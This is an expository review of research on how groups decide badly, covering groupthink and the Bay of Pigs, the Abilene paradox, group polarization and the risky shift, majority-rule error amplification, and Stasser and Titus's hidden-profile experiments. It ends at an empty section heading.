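# Group polarization, hidden profiles and information cascades as alternatives to groupthink

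## Groupthink and the Abilene paradox: theories built on case histories

Groupthink is a theory of why groups of capable people make bad decisions. The Yale psychologist Irving Janis proposed it in 1971 and expanded it the next year in his book *Victims of Groupthink*. He argued that members of a close-knit group under stress come to want agreement more than the right answer, stop examining the alternatives, and choose badly. The writer William H. Whyte had coined the word in 1952, but it was Janis's usage that spread. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) notes that people have since blamed groupthink for events ranging from the Salem witch trials to Brexit.

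Many researchers prefer other accounts of how groups fail. In group polarization, discussion moves members further in the direction they already leaned. In a hidden profile, the facts that everyone knows favour a worse option, and the best one becomes clear only when members pool what each of them alone knows. In an information cascade, people rationally follow those who chose before them and ignore their own evidence. In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately reject a view but think most others accept it. Writers often add the Abilene paradox, which management professor Jerry Harvey named in 1974, in which a group agrees on something none of its members wants.

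Groupthink and the Abilene paradox both began as explanations of particular decisions that had gone wrong. By contrast, psychologists have studied polarization and hidden profiles mainly in experiments, and work on cascades and pluralistic ignorance relies on formal models, laboratory games and surveys.

### Janis's causal chain

*Groupthink*, the article in which Janis introduced the theory, starts with a question John F. Kennedy asked after the Bay of Pigs, "How could we have been so stupid?" In April 1961 Kennedy had let the Central Intelligence Agency land a brigade of Cuban exiles in Cuba to bring down Fidel Castro, and Castro's forces defeated it within days. The advisers who went along with the plan included Dean Rusk, Robert McNamara and the historian Arthur Schlesinger. Janis looked at the group because he did not think stupidity or any one man's blind spots could explain what they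 did. After reading hundreds of documents on this and other American failures, he concluded that the members' wish to agree had overridden their judgment of the alternatives.

His later books turned the idea into a model with several stages. As Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, set it out, the chain runs like this:

1. The group is cohesive. Janis held that groupthink cannot occur without at least moderate cohesion, but that cohesion alone does not produce it.
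2. Other conditions make it likely. Some are structural faults: the group is cut off from outsiders, has no tradition of impartial leadership and no norm of methodical procedure, and its members share a background and an ideology. The rest are sources of stress, such as an outside threat with little hope of a better solution than the leader's, or low self-esteem after recent failures.
3. These conditions produce concurrence-seeking, a drive toward agreement for its own sake.
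4. Eight symptoms follow: an illusion of invulnerability, shared rationalizations that explain away warnings, unquestioned belief in the group's morality, stereotypes of opponents, pressure on dissenters, self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, and self-appointed "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information out.
5. Decision making becomes defective. Members consider few alternatives, do not re-examine the option they favour or those they rejected, search poorly for information and read it selectively, and make no contingency plans. A good outcome becomes unlikely.

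Janis illustrated most of the symptoms with the Bay of Pigs. Kennedy's advisers assumed that they could keep the American role secret, even after news of the plan began to leak. They believed that obsolete B-26 bombers could knock out Castro's air force in one surprise attack, and nobody pressed the CIA's planners about it. Kennedy raised more sceptical questions than most of those present, but he let the CIA's men rebut each doubt immediately. When he polled the room, he did not call on Schlesinger, whose misgivings he knew. Schlesinger had set out his objections in a memorandum but said little in meetings. Robert Kennedy took him aside at a birthday party and told him not to push the matter, because the president had made up his mind. Rusk never passed on the objections of three officials outside the group.

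Janis thought that as a group becomes more cohesive, its members feel a stronger inner reluctance to create disunity, which inclines them to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes. Their doubts fade, often before anyone has voiced them. He did not think that members keep quiet because they fear punishment, since in his view people who feel accepted are freer to say what they like.

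Janis developed the theory of groupthink from a small set of cases. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) describes how he worked out the symptoms by comparing four fiascoes (Pearl Harbor, the decision to cross into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam) with two successful decisions, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. In 1982 he added the Watergate cover-up, which he came to regard as his best example. He used it both as evidence for the theory and as the source of two new antecedents, shared ideology and stress from external threats.

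Watergate also shows how much freedom an analyst has in interpreting a case history. The social psychologist Bertram Raven examined the relations among twelve men around Richard Nixon and found that they were bound by loyalty to Nixon but had little of the mutual liking that Janis's theory requires. Janis replied that the real decision-making group consisted of only five men, who did get on when they made the crucial decisions. He may have been right, but a theory is hard to disprove when its central condition depends on whom the analyst counts as part of the group.

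### How the model fared when tested

Later researchers re-examined Janis's cases with stricter methods and found support for part of his causal chain. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues coded ten historical decisions by sorting a fixed set of statements according to how well each described the group. As Esser reports, their coding agreed with Janis about which of his seven cases were groupthink. It also linked structural faults to concurrence-seeking, concurrence-seeking to the symptoms, and the symptoms to defective decisions, but cohesion and stress contributed almost nothing. The coders relied on books and articles written by people who knew how each decision had turned out, so even the links they found are less certain than they appear.

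In his 1989 reanalysis, Clark McCauley found that all of the decisions he examined, good and bad, came from cohesive groups under threat, so these cases cannot show whether cohesion or threat makes any difference. He then checked six groupthink decisions for six other antecedents and counted 21 present and 15 absent. Watergate had all six, and without it, as Aldag and Fuller point out, the tally is 15 present and 15 absent.

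In 1987, Janis published a study of 19 international crises with Gregory Herek and Paul Huth. The more defects they found in a president's decision process, the worse the outcome was for American interests. This supports the last link in the theory's causal chain, from careless procedure to bad outcomes, but we would expect that link even without the theory of groupthink.

Cohesion found even less support as a cause of groupthink in laboratory studies, where researchers could vary the conditions directly. In 1977 Matie Flowers gave student teams a school personnel crisis to solve. Some teams were made up of acquaintances and others of strangers, and she trained some leaders to press for their own solution and others to invite discussion. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members knew each other made no such difference. In 1985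 Carrie Leana found that members of noncohesive groups censored themselves more than members of cohesive ones, the reverse of what Janis predicted. A year later Gregory Moorhead and John Montanari reported that cohesion was associated with more dissent.

Leadership has the best empirical support of any of the antecedents. In a later experiment, *Testing the groupthink model*, groups whose leaders promoted their own preferred solution showed more symptoms of groupthink, discussed fewer facts and decided faster. Aldag and Fuller are wary of results like this because cause and effect overlap. A leader who pushes one option and discourages talk of others has, almost by definition, produced an incomplete survey of alternatives.

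Some evidence does support Janis on cohesion. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues gave groups labels to strengthen cohesion and also threatened members' self-esteem. The combination produced the poor decisions that Janis described. The researchers attribute the result to members' efforts to maintain the group's identity, which keeps Janis's link between cohesion and poor decisions but changes the mechanism.

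Won-Woo Park's *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables* (2000) is the most complete test of the model. Park assembled 64 groups of four people, videotaped their discussions and measured all 24 variables in the model. The data confirmed two of the 23 predicted relationships. According to Aldag, another seven were statistically significant in the wrong direction, which leaves 14 with no reliable effect. Park nevertheless described Janis's predictions as "only partially correct".

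That seems generous, because 23 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce about one significant result by chance alone, so two confirmations are weak support. The modest number of groups might explain the fourteen null results but cannot easily explain the seven reversals. The study is limited, though, because Park assembled the groups for the experiment. Four people playing roles in a scenario lack the shared history of Kennedy's inner circle and face much lower stakes. Park's result is therefore strong evidence against groupthink as a general account of group decisions, but weaker evidence against it as an account of political leaders in a crisis, which is where Janis applied it.

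Aldag and Fuller had found seven years earlier that no study had tested the whole model and that none had produced results fully consistent with it. They also objected that most of the support came from looking back at fiascoes, since people who know that a decision failed tend to infer that the process behind it was bad. When test results were disappointing, some defenders retreated to the weaker claim that a few of the symptoms are enough to show groupthink. Aldag and Fuller replied that pressure toward consensus and confidence in the decision are common to many groups, including successful ones. Janis also rejected the weaker claim, insisting in 1989 that an analyst must find practically all the symptoms, along with the antecedents and the defects.

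The psychologist Robert Baron drew nearly the opposite lesson in 2005. He held that the symptoms are real but arise in far more groups than the special kind to which Janis confined them. This fits the laboratory record quite well, since it explains why self-censorship occurs without cohesion. It also makes the symptoms less informative when they are found in a failed decision. If members of most groups censor themselves and overestimate their unanimity, an investigator will find both in almost any fiasco, and would find them in many successes too.

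### The Abilene paradox

Harvey's story is about his own family. On a July afternoon in Coleman, Texas, with the temperature at 104 degrees Fahrenheit, he was playing dominoes with his wife and her parents when his father-in-law proposed driving 53 miles to Abilene for dinner at a cafeteria. His wife said it sounded like a great idea. Harvey didn't want to drive through a dust storm in a Buick with no air conditioning, but he assumed that he was the only one who felt that way, and said he hoped his mother-in-law wanted to go. She said that of course she did. Four hours later, after a miserable drive and a bad meal, she admitted that she would rather have stayed at home, and it turned out that the others would have too. The father-in-law had suggested the trip only because he thought his visitors might be bored.

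Harvey (1974), in *The Abilene Paradox*, argued that organizations often do what their members privately think is a mistake. In his main business example, the president, the vice-president for research and the research manager of a company he calls Ozyx each told a consultant in private that an expensive project would fail. None had told the others, because each believed the others were committed to it. They met, praised the project and voted unanimously to fund it for another year, and the company later failed to meet a payroll. Harvey argued that people become anxious about acting on their beliefs because they imagine disastrous consequences, and he traced this anxiety to a fear of being cut off from other people.

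Harvey called this a failure to manage agreement. In groupthink, members persuade themselves that the plan is good, but in the Abilene paradox they never believe in it and misjudge each other's opinions. Harvey thought that such people often feel a pressure to conform that nobody is exerting. He therefore advised anyone with doubts to state them and ask what the others thought, because they might already agree, whereas Janis wanted leaders to encourage more disagreement.

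Harvey wrote that he would reclassify many of Janis's examples as mismanaged agreement, and the record does not rule this out. Schlesinger, for example, never came to believe in the Bay of Pigs plan. McCauley concluded that in two of the six groupthink decisions he studied, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, some members had complied in public without being persuaded. A historian choosing between groupthink and mismanaged agreement would need to know what each adviser privately thought before the outcome was known, and memoirs written after a disaster are poor evidence of that.

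The family trip has the same weakness. In an epilogue to a 1988 reprint, Harvey admitted that he could not prove scientifically that the paradox occurs. His in-laws might really have wanted to go and changed their story after a bad afternoon.

There is still little systematic evidence on the Abilene paradox. Vincent Bagire (2010) interviewed 68 employees of a Ugandan business school about a meeting at which staff had voted to support a lawsuit against a government ministry. Most said they had never thought the lawsuit was a solution but had believed that others strongly favoured it. These interviews are better evidence than a single anecdote, but they also rely on what people said about a decision after making it. Lia Flores, Rachel Mannahan and Jinyeong Sohn (2023) ran an online experiment with more than 600 participants and found that people who care more about others are more likely to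 end up in an Abilene paradox, especially when they do not speak first. That result fits Harvey's story of a family trying to please one another. Neither study shows how often this happens in real organizations.

The management scholar Rosabeth Moss Kanter, commenting on the reprint, split the paradox into pluralistic ignorance about what others think and an unwillingness to speak up. Pluralistic ignorance has its own research literature, which probably gives the Abilene paradox most of its scientific standing.

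### *Wiser* and the objection from politics

By the time the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the psychologist Reid Hastie wrote their book on group decisions, the case against Janis was familiar. Sunstein and Hastie (2015), in *Wiser*, observe that many people blame groupthink for bad decisions without a clear idea of what the term means. The political philosopher Spiekermann, in *Predicting When the Mob is Smart*, a review of the book, quotes its verdict that Janis's account is "akin to a work of literature". In its place the authors put four failures, which they had already laid out in *Four Failures of Deliberating Groups* (2008):

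- Groups often amplify the errors of their members instead of correcting them.
- Members follow whoever spoke or acted first, and a cascade begins.
- Discussion polarizes the group.
- Information that everyone shares crowds out information that only a few members hold.

Sunstein and Hastie trace all four to informational signals, reputational pressure, or both. A member who hears several colleagues support a plan may sensibly treat their support as evidence and drop her own doubt. Or she may keep the doubt but stay silent for fear of what they will think of her. The informational explanation departs further from Janis, because it shows how a group can go wrong without cohesion, a crisis or a desire for harmony, even when every member reasons sensibly.

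The practical advice changed less than the theory did. In *How to defeat groupthink* (2015), a short summary of their argument, Sunstein and Hastie tell leaders not to state a firm view at the outset. Janis had given much the same advice, and it is the part of his model best supported by experiments.

Reviewers found *Wiser* useful but somewhat under-documented. Spiekermann wanted more careful sourcing for some of its most important points, including the claim that groups amplify errors, and remarked that most research on biases concerns individuals. Collins (2018), in *Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie's Wiser*, warned that many of its points about biased groups rest on single studies.

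The political scientist Paul 't Hart, who had worked in Janis's tradition for years, argues in *Groups are dumber than you think (but we can make them smarter)* (2015) that the experiments behind the book leave out power, politics, professional cultures and institutional interests. In a real cabinet or boardroom, these factors determine who attends, who speaks and what a person risks by objecting, and no one can control them the way an experimenter controls conditions. He credits Janis and his successors with trying to account for them.

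Case histories preserve details that laboratory experiments miss. When Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger to drop his objections, he spoke as the president's brother, and an experiment with students probably couldn't reproduce the force of that. Case histories can also show that a mechanism operated at least once, and most of the hypotheses came from them.

Case histories do not show that the proposed mechanism caused the failure. If an analyst picks decisions because they ended badly, and then finds a domineering leader or a silent dissenter in each, nobody can tell how often the same things precede success. The remedy is to study groups that met Janis's conditions and did well. Christopher Neck and Moorhead found one in 1992, the jury in the trial of the carmaker John DeLorean. According to Esser, five of the antecedents were present but none of the symptoms, and the two researchers credited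 the jury's methodical procedure. Few such studies exist. 't Hart's objection is a good reason to be cautious about applying laboratory findings to cabinet decisions, but explanations based on power and politics need comparison cases as much as those based on cohesion did. In an experiment, researchers can ask each member for an opinion before anyone else has spoken, which historians of the Bay of Pigs cannot do.

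## Discussion experiments: group polarization and amplified errors

James Stoner, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran an experiment of this kind in 1961. He used "choice dilemmas", short stories in which someone must choose between a safe option and a riskier one with a better payoff. In one, Mr. A, an electrical engineer with a wife and child, has a secure job on a modest salary. A small new company offers him higher pay and perhaps a share in the ownership, but the company might not last. Participants imagine advising Mr. A and mark the lowest chance of the company's success at which he should take the job: 1 in 10, 3 in 10, and so on up to 9 in 10, or not at all. A lower number means a greater willingness to take risks.

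Each participant first answered the dilemmas alone. Groups then discussed them and agreed on an answer to each, which Stoner compared with the average of the members' individual answers. The groups accepted lower chances of success than that average, although earlier research had suggested they would settle near it. Other researchers confirmed this risky shift and found that members' private answers shifted too, even when measured two to six weeks later.

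Mr. A's problem has no right answer, so the risky shift is not in itself a mistake. Stoner had shown that discussion changes what people choose, but not whether it makes their choices worse.

### From the risky shift to group polarization

On some dilemmas, American groups instead became more cautious after discussion. Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, an excerpt from *Wiser*, mentions two: whether to marry, and whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. Taiwanese groups became more cautious on many of the questions that made American groups bolder. Sunstein and Hastie attribute all these shifts to the members' initial leanings. On the questions where the two nationalities diverged, Americans had leaned toward risk and Taiwanese away from it, and discussion moved each group further in the direction of its initial median.

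In 1969 the social psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that the effect did not depend on risk. They had French secondary-school students discuss Charles de Gaulle, whom the students mildly favoured, and Americans, whom they mildly disliked. After discussion the students thought better of de Gaulle and worse of Americans. Moscovici and Zavalloni called this group polarization. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, they expected it whenever a subject engages people personally, unlike the task of judging line lengths in a conformity experiment.

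"Polarization" here describes a change within a single group, whereas in politics it usually means that two camps move apart.

### Why discussion moves people

One explanation is that people hear new arguments. Suppose six people all think Mr. A should take the job, and each can think of three reasons for it and one against. If they don't all have the same three reasons, each will hear several new ones for taking the job and few against it. Everyone then has better grounds for the original view. On this account, discussion should have little effect when the members already know the same arguments.

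The rival explanation, social comparison, is that people want to look good by the group's standards. Someone who thinks of himself as fairly bold discovers that the others are just as bold, and takes a bolder position to stay ahead of them. If this is right, learning the others' positions should be enough to produce a shift, whatever their reasons.

Researchers tried to separate the effects of social comparison and persuasive arguments by telling participants what others had chosen without giving reasons, or by supplying arguments without revealing who held which view. Both methods produced shifts. Evenly split groups allow a sharper test. If people compare themselves with those on their own side, each side should become more extreme and the gap should widen. If they respond to arguments, the gap should narrow as each side hears reasons it had not considered. *Depolarization of attitudes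 in groups* describes two experiments with 455 undergraduates in which the gap narrowed a great deal. Ordinary polarization also appeared but was small by comparison. This favours the arguments theory, although a defender of social comparison could reply that members were comparing themselves with the whole group.

Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur, the main advocates of the arguments theory, maintained in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* (1977) that it could adequately explain polarization by itself. They were answering Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron, who thought that social comparison motivated a shift and that arguments made the shift easier.

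Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis, which combined 33 effects from 21 articles, supported both persuasive arguments and social comparison as mechanisms of group polarization, with average correlations of about 0.75 and 0.44 respectively. Isenberg concluded that the two usually work together and that arguments tend to have the larger effect. The correlations partly reflect how strongly each experimenter manipulated each factor, so they are a poor guide to what happens in an ordinary meeting.

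Later work added other causes. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members stated their own view and how often they heard others' views. Stating a view repeatedly made it more extreme, especially in groups whose members reused each other's arguments. Sunstein and Hastie emphasize that people who are unsure tend to take moderate positions, and become more extreme when agreement from others makes them more confident. Michael Hogg, John Turner and Barbara Davidson argued in 1990 that people conform to what they see as typical of their group, and that this perceived norm becomes more extreme when they contrast the group with outsiders. As they had predicted, groups in their experiment moved toward caution on cautious items and toward risk on risky ones.

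Part of the shift in group decisions may be simple arithmetic. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, note that a group that adopts the majority's view will often look more extreme than the average of its members. Suppose five people advise Mr. A to accept odds of 1, 3, 3, 3 and 9 in 10. Their average is 3.8. If the group goes with what most of them want, it will answer 3, and an experimenter will record a risky shift even though nobody has changed their mind. Group decisions alone are therefore weak evidence that discussion has changed anyone's opinion. But arithmetic can't explain the whole shift, because members' private answers also move.

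A shift away from the median is harder to explain this way. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members and found that juries' dollar awards were systematically higher than the median juror had wanted beforehand. Sunstein and Hastie count this as polarization, but the original paper attributes it to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that gives arguments for higher awards an advantage. If that is right, the awards rose because of what the jurors were discussing, and would have risen even where jurors started out lenient.

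### Like-minded groups and mixed groups

In the best-known test with political opinions, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. They checked that the participants fitted their city's reputation and put them into groups of about six from the same city. Everyone first recorded their views anonymously on global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The groups then discussed each issue and tried to reach a joint position, and the participants recorded their own views again.

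People from Boulder became more liberal on all three issues, and people from Colorado Springs became more conservative. The groups' joint positions were more extreme than their members' initial averages. The members' anonymous answers afterwards were also more extreme, which suggests that they had not just been going along with the others in public. Members of the same group also agreed with each other more than before, and the two cities' views overlapped less.

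The study had only 63 people in about ten groups, and members of a group influence each other, so their answers are not independent. No group mixed people from the two cities, so the study cannot show how much of the change was due to like-mindedness.

American appeals courts allow such a comparison because they hear cases in panels of three whose political make-up varies. Chicago Booth's excerpt reports that in cases about sex discrimination, the environment and workers' rights, Democratic appointees voted far more liberally on all-Democratic panels than on panels with at least one Republican appointee. Republican appointees likewise voted far more conservatively on all-Republican panels than on panels with at least one Democratic appointee. But a judge's vote can differ from their private opinion, since an outnumbered judge may decide that a dissent is not worth writing.

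Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, often give a different result from the Colorado experiment. The organizers recruit a random sample of the public, send everyone briefing materials that set out competing arguments, and assign people to mixed small groups. Trained moderators try to keep anyone from dominating. Participants can question experts from different sides, and at the end they fill in a confidential questionnaire without having to agree on anything. When Fishkin, Robert Luskin and Kyu Hahn examined the small groups in several of these polls, they found no regular tendency to polarize. In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together near Dallas for a long weekend, and Democrats and Republicans moved closer on many of the proposals that had divided them most.

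Deliberative polls change several things at once, so it is hard to say which one prevents polarization. The student groups that were evenly split had no briefings of this kind, and their members still moved toward each other. This suggests that a mixture of opinions does much to prevent polarization. If so, polarization is more a risk for groups that begin with a shared leaning than a general defect of discussion. Many boards, campaigns and cabinets do begin with one.

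Like-minded groups don't always polarize. Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola asked people factual questions, such as how the number of unauthorized immigrants in the United States had changed over ten years, and then showed them the answers of others in the same political camp. According to *Empirica*, the participants' answers became more accurate and less polarized. When reviewers objected that the set-up did not feel political enough, the researchers redesigned it and got the same result. The participants saw only each other's answers and never discussed them, so this does not contradict the older experiments. It does suggest that learning what like-minded people think doesn't always make someone more extreme.

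### Do groups amplify errors?

Polarization leads to a worse answer only when the group starts out leaning the wrong way. Sunstein and Hastie accept this, and write that "no simple answer would make sense" to the question of whether polarization makes groups less accurate. In *Wiser* they also make the broader claim that groups often amplify their members' errors. Sunstein had already argued this about deliberating groups in *Group Judgments* (2005), but that article opens with a passage by Hastie and Daniel Gigone that points to a milder conclusion. On tasks without easily demonstrable solutions, they wrote, groups "tend to perform at the level of their average members."

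Whether errors grow depends heavily on how a group gets from its members' opinions to a decision. In 1973 the psychologist James Davis proposed a way to calculate this. He described each group by a social decision scheme, a rule such as "the majority wins" that turns members' initial preferences into a group decision. Suppose that a group has *n* members, that each errs independently with probability *p*, and that a group with *k* mistaken members ends up with the wrong answer with probability *d*ₖ. Then

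P(group errs) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ *d*ₖ, summed over *k* from 0 to *n*.

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of *n*, so the terms before *d*ₖ give the chance that the group starts with exactly *k* mistaken members. *d*ₖ represents the effect of the discussion.

If five people each err with probability 0.6, the chance that exactly three are wrong is 34.6 percent, that four are wrong 25.9 percent, and that all five are wrong 7.8 percent. If the majority wins, the group errs in all these cases, or 68 percent of the time. If a single correct member is enough to convince the rest, the group errs only when all five are wrong, or 8 percent of the time. The table adds two other rules and the results when each member errs with probability 0.4.

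| How the group decides | Members err 60% of the time | Members err 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The majority wins | 68% | 32% |
| One correct member convinces the rest | 8% | 1% |
| Every answer with a supporter has an equal chance | 53% | 47% |
| One mistaken member convinces the rest | 99% | 92% |

Majority rule therefore makes common errors more common and rare errors rarer. The effect is stronger in larger groups. With eleven members, an individual error rate of 60 percent becomes a group error rate of 75 percent.

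Groups come close to the second rule on problems such as simple mathematics, where a person who has the answer can show the others why it is right. Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for this. The members must share a way of judging answers, have enough information to find the right one, and be able to recognize it when they hear it. Whoever has the answer must also have the ability, motivation and time to explain it. Questions of politics, ethics or taste rarely meet these conditions, and some form of majority rule usually describes group decisions on them better, as it does most jury decisions.

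A wrong answer can still be easy to defend. R. Scott Tindale and colleagues tested people individually and then in groups of four for the conjunction error, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. When three of the four had avoided the error alone, the group still made it 58 percent of the time. When all four had made it alone, the group made it 90 percent of the time. Calculated from the counts that Kerr and colleagues reproduce, the overall error rate was about 66 percent for individuals and 73 percent for groups, so discussion amplified the error by only about seven percentage points.

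Kerr and colleagues reviewed the research on 15 biases of judgment and found no general pattern. Groups were sometimes more biased than individuals, sometimes less and sometimes about the same. Amplification was the most common result, but it did not predominate. The reviewers found fewer than 30 studies comparing groups with individuals, including only one for each of seven biases.

They also showed that the same bias can grow or shrink in a group depending on where opinion starts. Suppose newspaper stories about a defendant, which jurors are supposed to ignore, make each juror 10 percentage points more likely to favour conviction. If the evidence is balanced, the stories might raise that probability from 45 to 55 percent. In juries of five that follow the majority, the conviction rate would then rise from about 41 to 59 percent, nearly twice the effect on each juror. If the evidence is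 weak and the stories raise the probability from 5 to 15 percent, the jury's conviction rate rises by only about 2.5 points.

Real experiments fit this fairly well. Robert MacCoun found that a defendant's looks changed the conviction rate by 12 percentage points among individual mock jurors and by 18 points among juries of four. Martin Kaplan and Lynn Miller instead found that discussion reduced bias, using an attempted-manslaughter case in which one lawyer behaved obnoxiously. Before deliberating, jurors thought the defendant guiltier if the obnoxious lawyer was his own. After ten minutes of discussion in juries of twelve, the difference was no longer significant. Kaplan thought talk about the evidence had displaced the bias. Kerr and colleagues point out that majority rule alone would predict the same result, because Kaplan and Miller had made the evidence either strong or weak, which pushed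 opinion toward one end of the scale.

*Wiser* gives a more definite list of which biases get worse in groups and which get milder. The table compares part of that list, as Collins summarizes it, with the earlier review.

| Bias | *Wiser* | Kerr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs: continuing because of what one has already spent | Worse in groups | Worse, in one study |
| Representativeness: judging probability by resemblance | Worse | One study: worse on one problem, no different on another |
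| Framing: choosing differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses | Worse | Studies disagree |
| Overconfidence | Worse | Groups are more confident, but studies disagree on whether they are more overconfident |
| Availability: judging probability by how easily examples come to mind | Milder | Marginally milder, in one study |
| Hindsight: thinking afterwards that the outcome was predictable | Milder | Slightly milder, in one study |

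Sunstein and Hastie also report that groups are more likely than individuals to underestimate how long a task will take, and less likely to anchor on the first number they hear or to assume that others share their tastes. *Wiser* appeared nearly twenty years after the review and could draw on newer studies. On framing, however, Collins found that the paper cited in the book describes little consistency between studies.

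Spiekermann generalizes from the book's list that biases that push everyone the same way get worse in groups, while those that push people in different directions tend to cancel out. This is a sensible first guess, and majority rule explains why it works for some biases. But a shared direction is not enough to make a bias worse. If only 40 percent of people make a given mistake, majority rule will reduce it even if they all make it in the same way.

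In one experiment that Collins describes from *Wiser*, people answered questions alone and then in groups. When most members had known the right answer, the group got it right 79 percent of the time, and when most had been wrong, the group still got it right 44 percent of the time. Overall, the groups answered 66 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 62 percent for the average individual. The improvement was small, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that discussion generally amplifies errors.

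Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, are more positive about discussion. They cite several studies in which small groups without time pressure made good use of what their members knew. They think this is because people who argue about an answer can examine the evidence behind it, and a good argument usually persuades them more than a confident tone.

The evidence supports the claim in *Wiser* that groups can amplify errors, and the risk is greatest when most members share a mistake and nobody can easily prove them wrong. The claim that groups often do so is harder to justify, because the experiments on bias are few and inconsistent. Kerr and colleagues also analyzed only groups whose members had all received the same information, while in most real groups some members know things the others do not.

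## Hidden-profile experiments: groups that miss what their members know

Three people must choose between two job applicants, Ann and Ben. There are eleven equally important facts, seven favouring Ann and four favouring Ben. All three people know the four facts favouring Ben, but only one of those favouring Ann. Each person also knows two more facts favouring Ann that neither of the others knows.

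| | Facts for Ann | Facts for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First member knows | A1, A2, A3 | B1, B2, B3, B4 |
| Second member knows | A1, A4, A5 | B1, B2, B3, B4 |
| Third member knows | A1, A6, A7 | B1, B2, B3, B4 |
| The group knows | A1 to A7 | B1 to B4 |

Each member counts three facts for Ann and four for Ben, so everyone arrives preferring Ben. Ann's lead appears only if they pool what they know. This is a hidden profile, where a good decision depends on the discussion. The example follows one in Stasser and Titus (1985), *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Stasser and Titus pointed out that when unshared facts are spread more evenly, members already prefer the better option and could simply vote.

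### The student-president experiment

Garold Stasser and William Titus gave groups of four students descriptions of three invented candidates for student body president. There were sixteen facts about each candidate, which other students had rated beforehand. By those ratings, candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C had four of each, and the rest were neutral. Calling A the best candidate means only that these facts favoured him.

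In some groups, everyone read all the facts. In others, each member saw all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, and all of B's good points but only one of his bad ones. In a third set of groups, two members read descriptions slanted toward B and two read descriptions slanted toward C. Stasser and Titus expected the resulting disagreement to make these groups examine the evidence more closely. The members of each group still had all the facts between them, and the researchers warned all participants that the others might know things they did not.

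| What the members had read | Members who preferred A beforehand | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 67% | 83% |
| Partial facts favouring B | 25% | 24% |
| Partial facts, half favouring B and half C | 21% | 12% |

When all the slanted descriptions favoured B, discussion made things slightly worse, raising private support for B from 61 to 75 percent. Stasser and Titus also asked participants, before and after the discussion, to write down what they remembered. In the groups with partial facts, members afterwards remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all read at the start. They did not remember noticeably more of his faults, although other members could have told them about several.

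Of the 56 groups, 52 chose a candidate who had started with at least as many supporters as any rival. Seven groups with partial facts chose A, and each happened to have at least two members who preferred him from the beginning. So the groups behaved much as if they had just counted votes. Either the unshared facts never came up, or they came up and made little difference.

### Unmentioned facts and first preferences

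Stasser and Titus thought that the unshared facts mostly went unmentioned. People recall only some of what they know during a discussion, and a fact that several people know has more chances to come up. Suppose each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that a fact known to *n* people comes up is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.3, a fact that four people know comes up 76 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a fact that one person knows.

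In the choice between Ann and Ben, each shared fact has three holders and a 66 percent chance of coming up. On average, the group will hear about 2.6 facts for Ben and 2.5 for Ann. Her lead of seven facts to four disappears even though nobody has hidden anything or argued unfairly. If a more thorough discussion raises *p* to 0.6, the group will hear about 4.5 facts for Ann and 3.7 for Ben, and she should win. Longer discussions would therefore often solve the problem if sampling were its only cause.

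Stasser and Titus also described a second bias. People tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, partly because these facts come to mind more easily and partly because others expect them to argue for their choice. In a hidden profile, this bias leads the group to talk even more about Ben.

Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt proposed a different explanation in 2003. They gave people partial information that favoured the wrong option, and then a record of a discussion that included every fact. Many still stuck with their first choice because they gave more weight to facts that supported it. If the same thing happens in a meeting, Ann's supporters can mention all seven of her strengths and the group can still choose someone else.

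An earlier finding by Daniel Gigone and Reid Hastie also suggests that much of a group's error arises before discussion begins. In 1993 they reported that the more members who knew a fact beforehand, the more it influenced the group's judgment, which they called the common knowledge effect. Shared facts have already shaped everyone's opinion by the time the meeting starts, so an unshared fact has to change opinions that members have already formed.

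In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies with 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more shared than unshared facts, by about two standard deviations. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. Groups also did better when they mentioned a larger proportion of their unshared facts. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for groupthink, and it supports the claim in *Wiser* that shared information crowds out unshared information, at least in tasks of this kind.

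The formula predicts that groups will mention shared facts much more often than unshared ones, even when everyone is equally willing to mention every fact. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Torsten Reimer and colleagues found that the gap was smaller than sampling predicts, so groups seem to compensate partly for the advantage shared facts have. A discussion full of shared facts is therefore weak evidence that members are neglecting the unshared ones. Groups probably fail so often because of members' first preferences as well as sampling.

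### What helps and what does not

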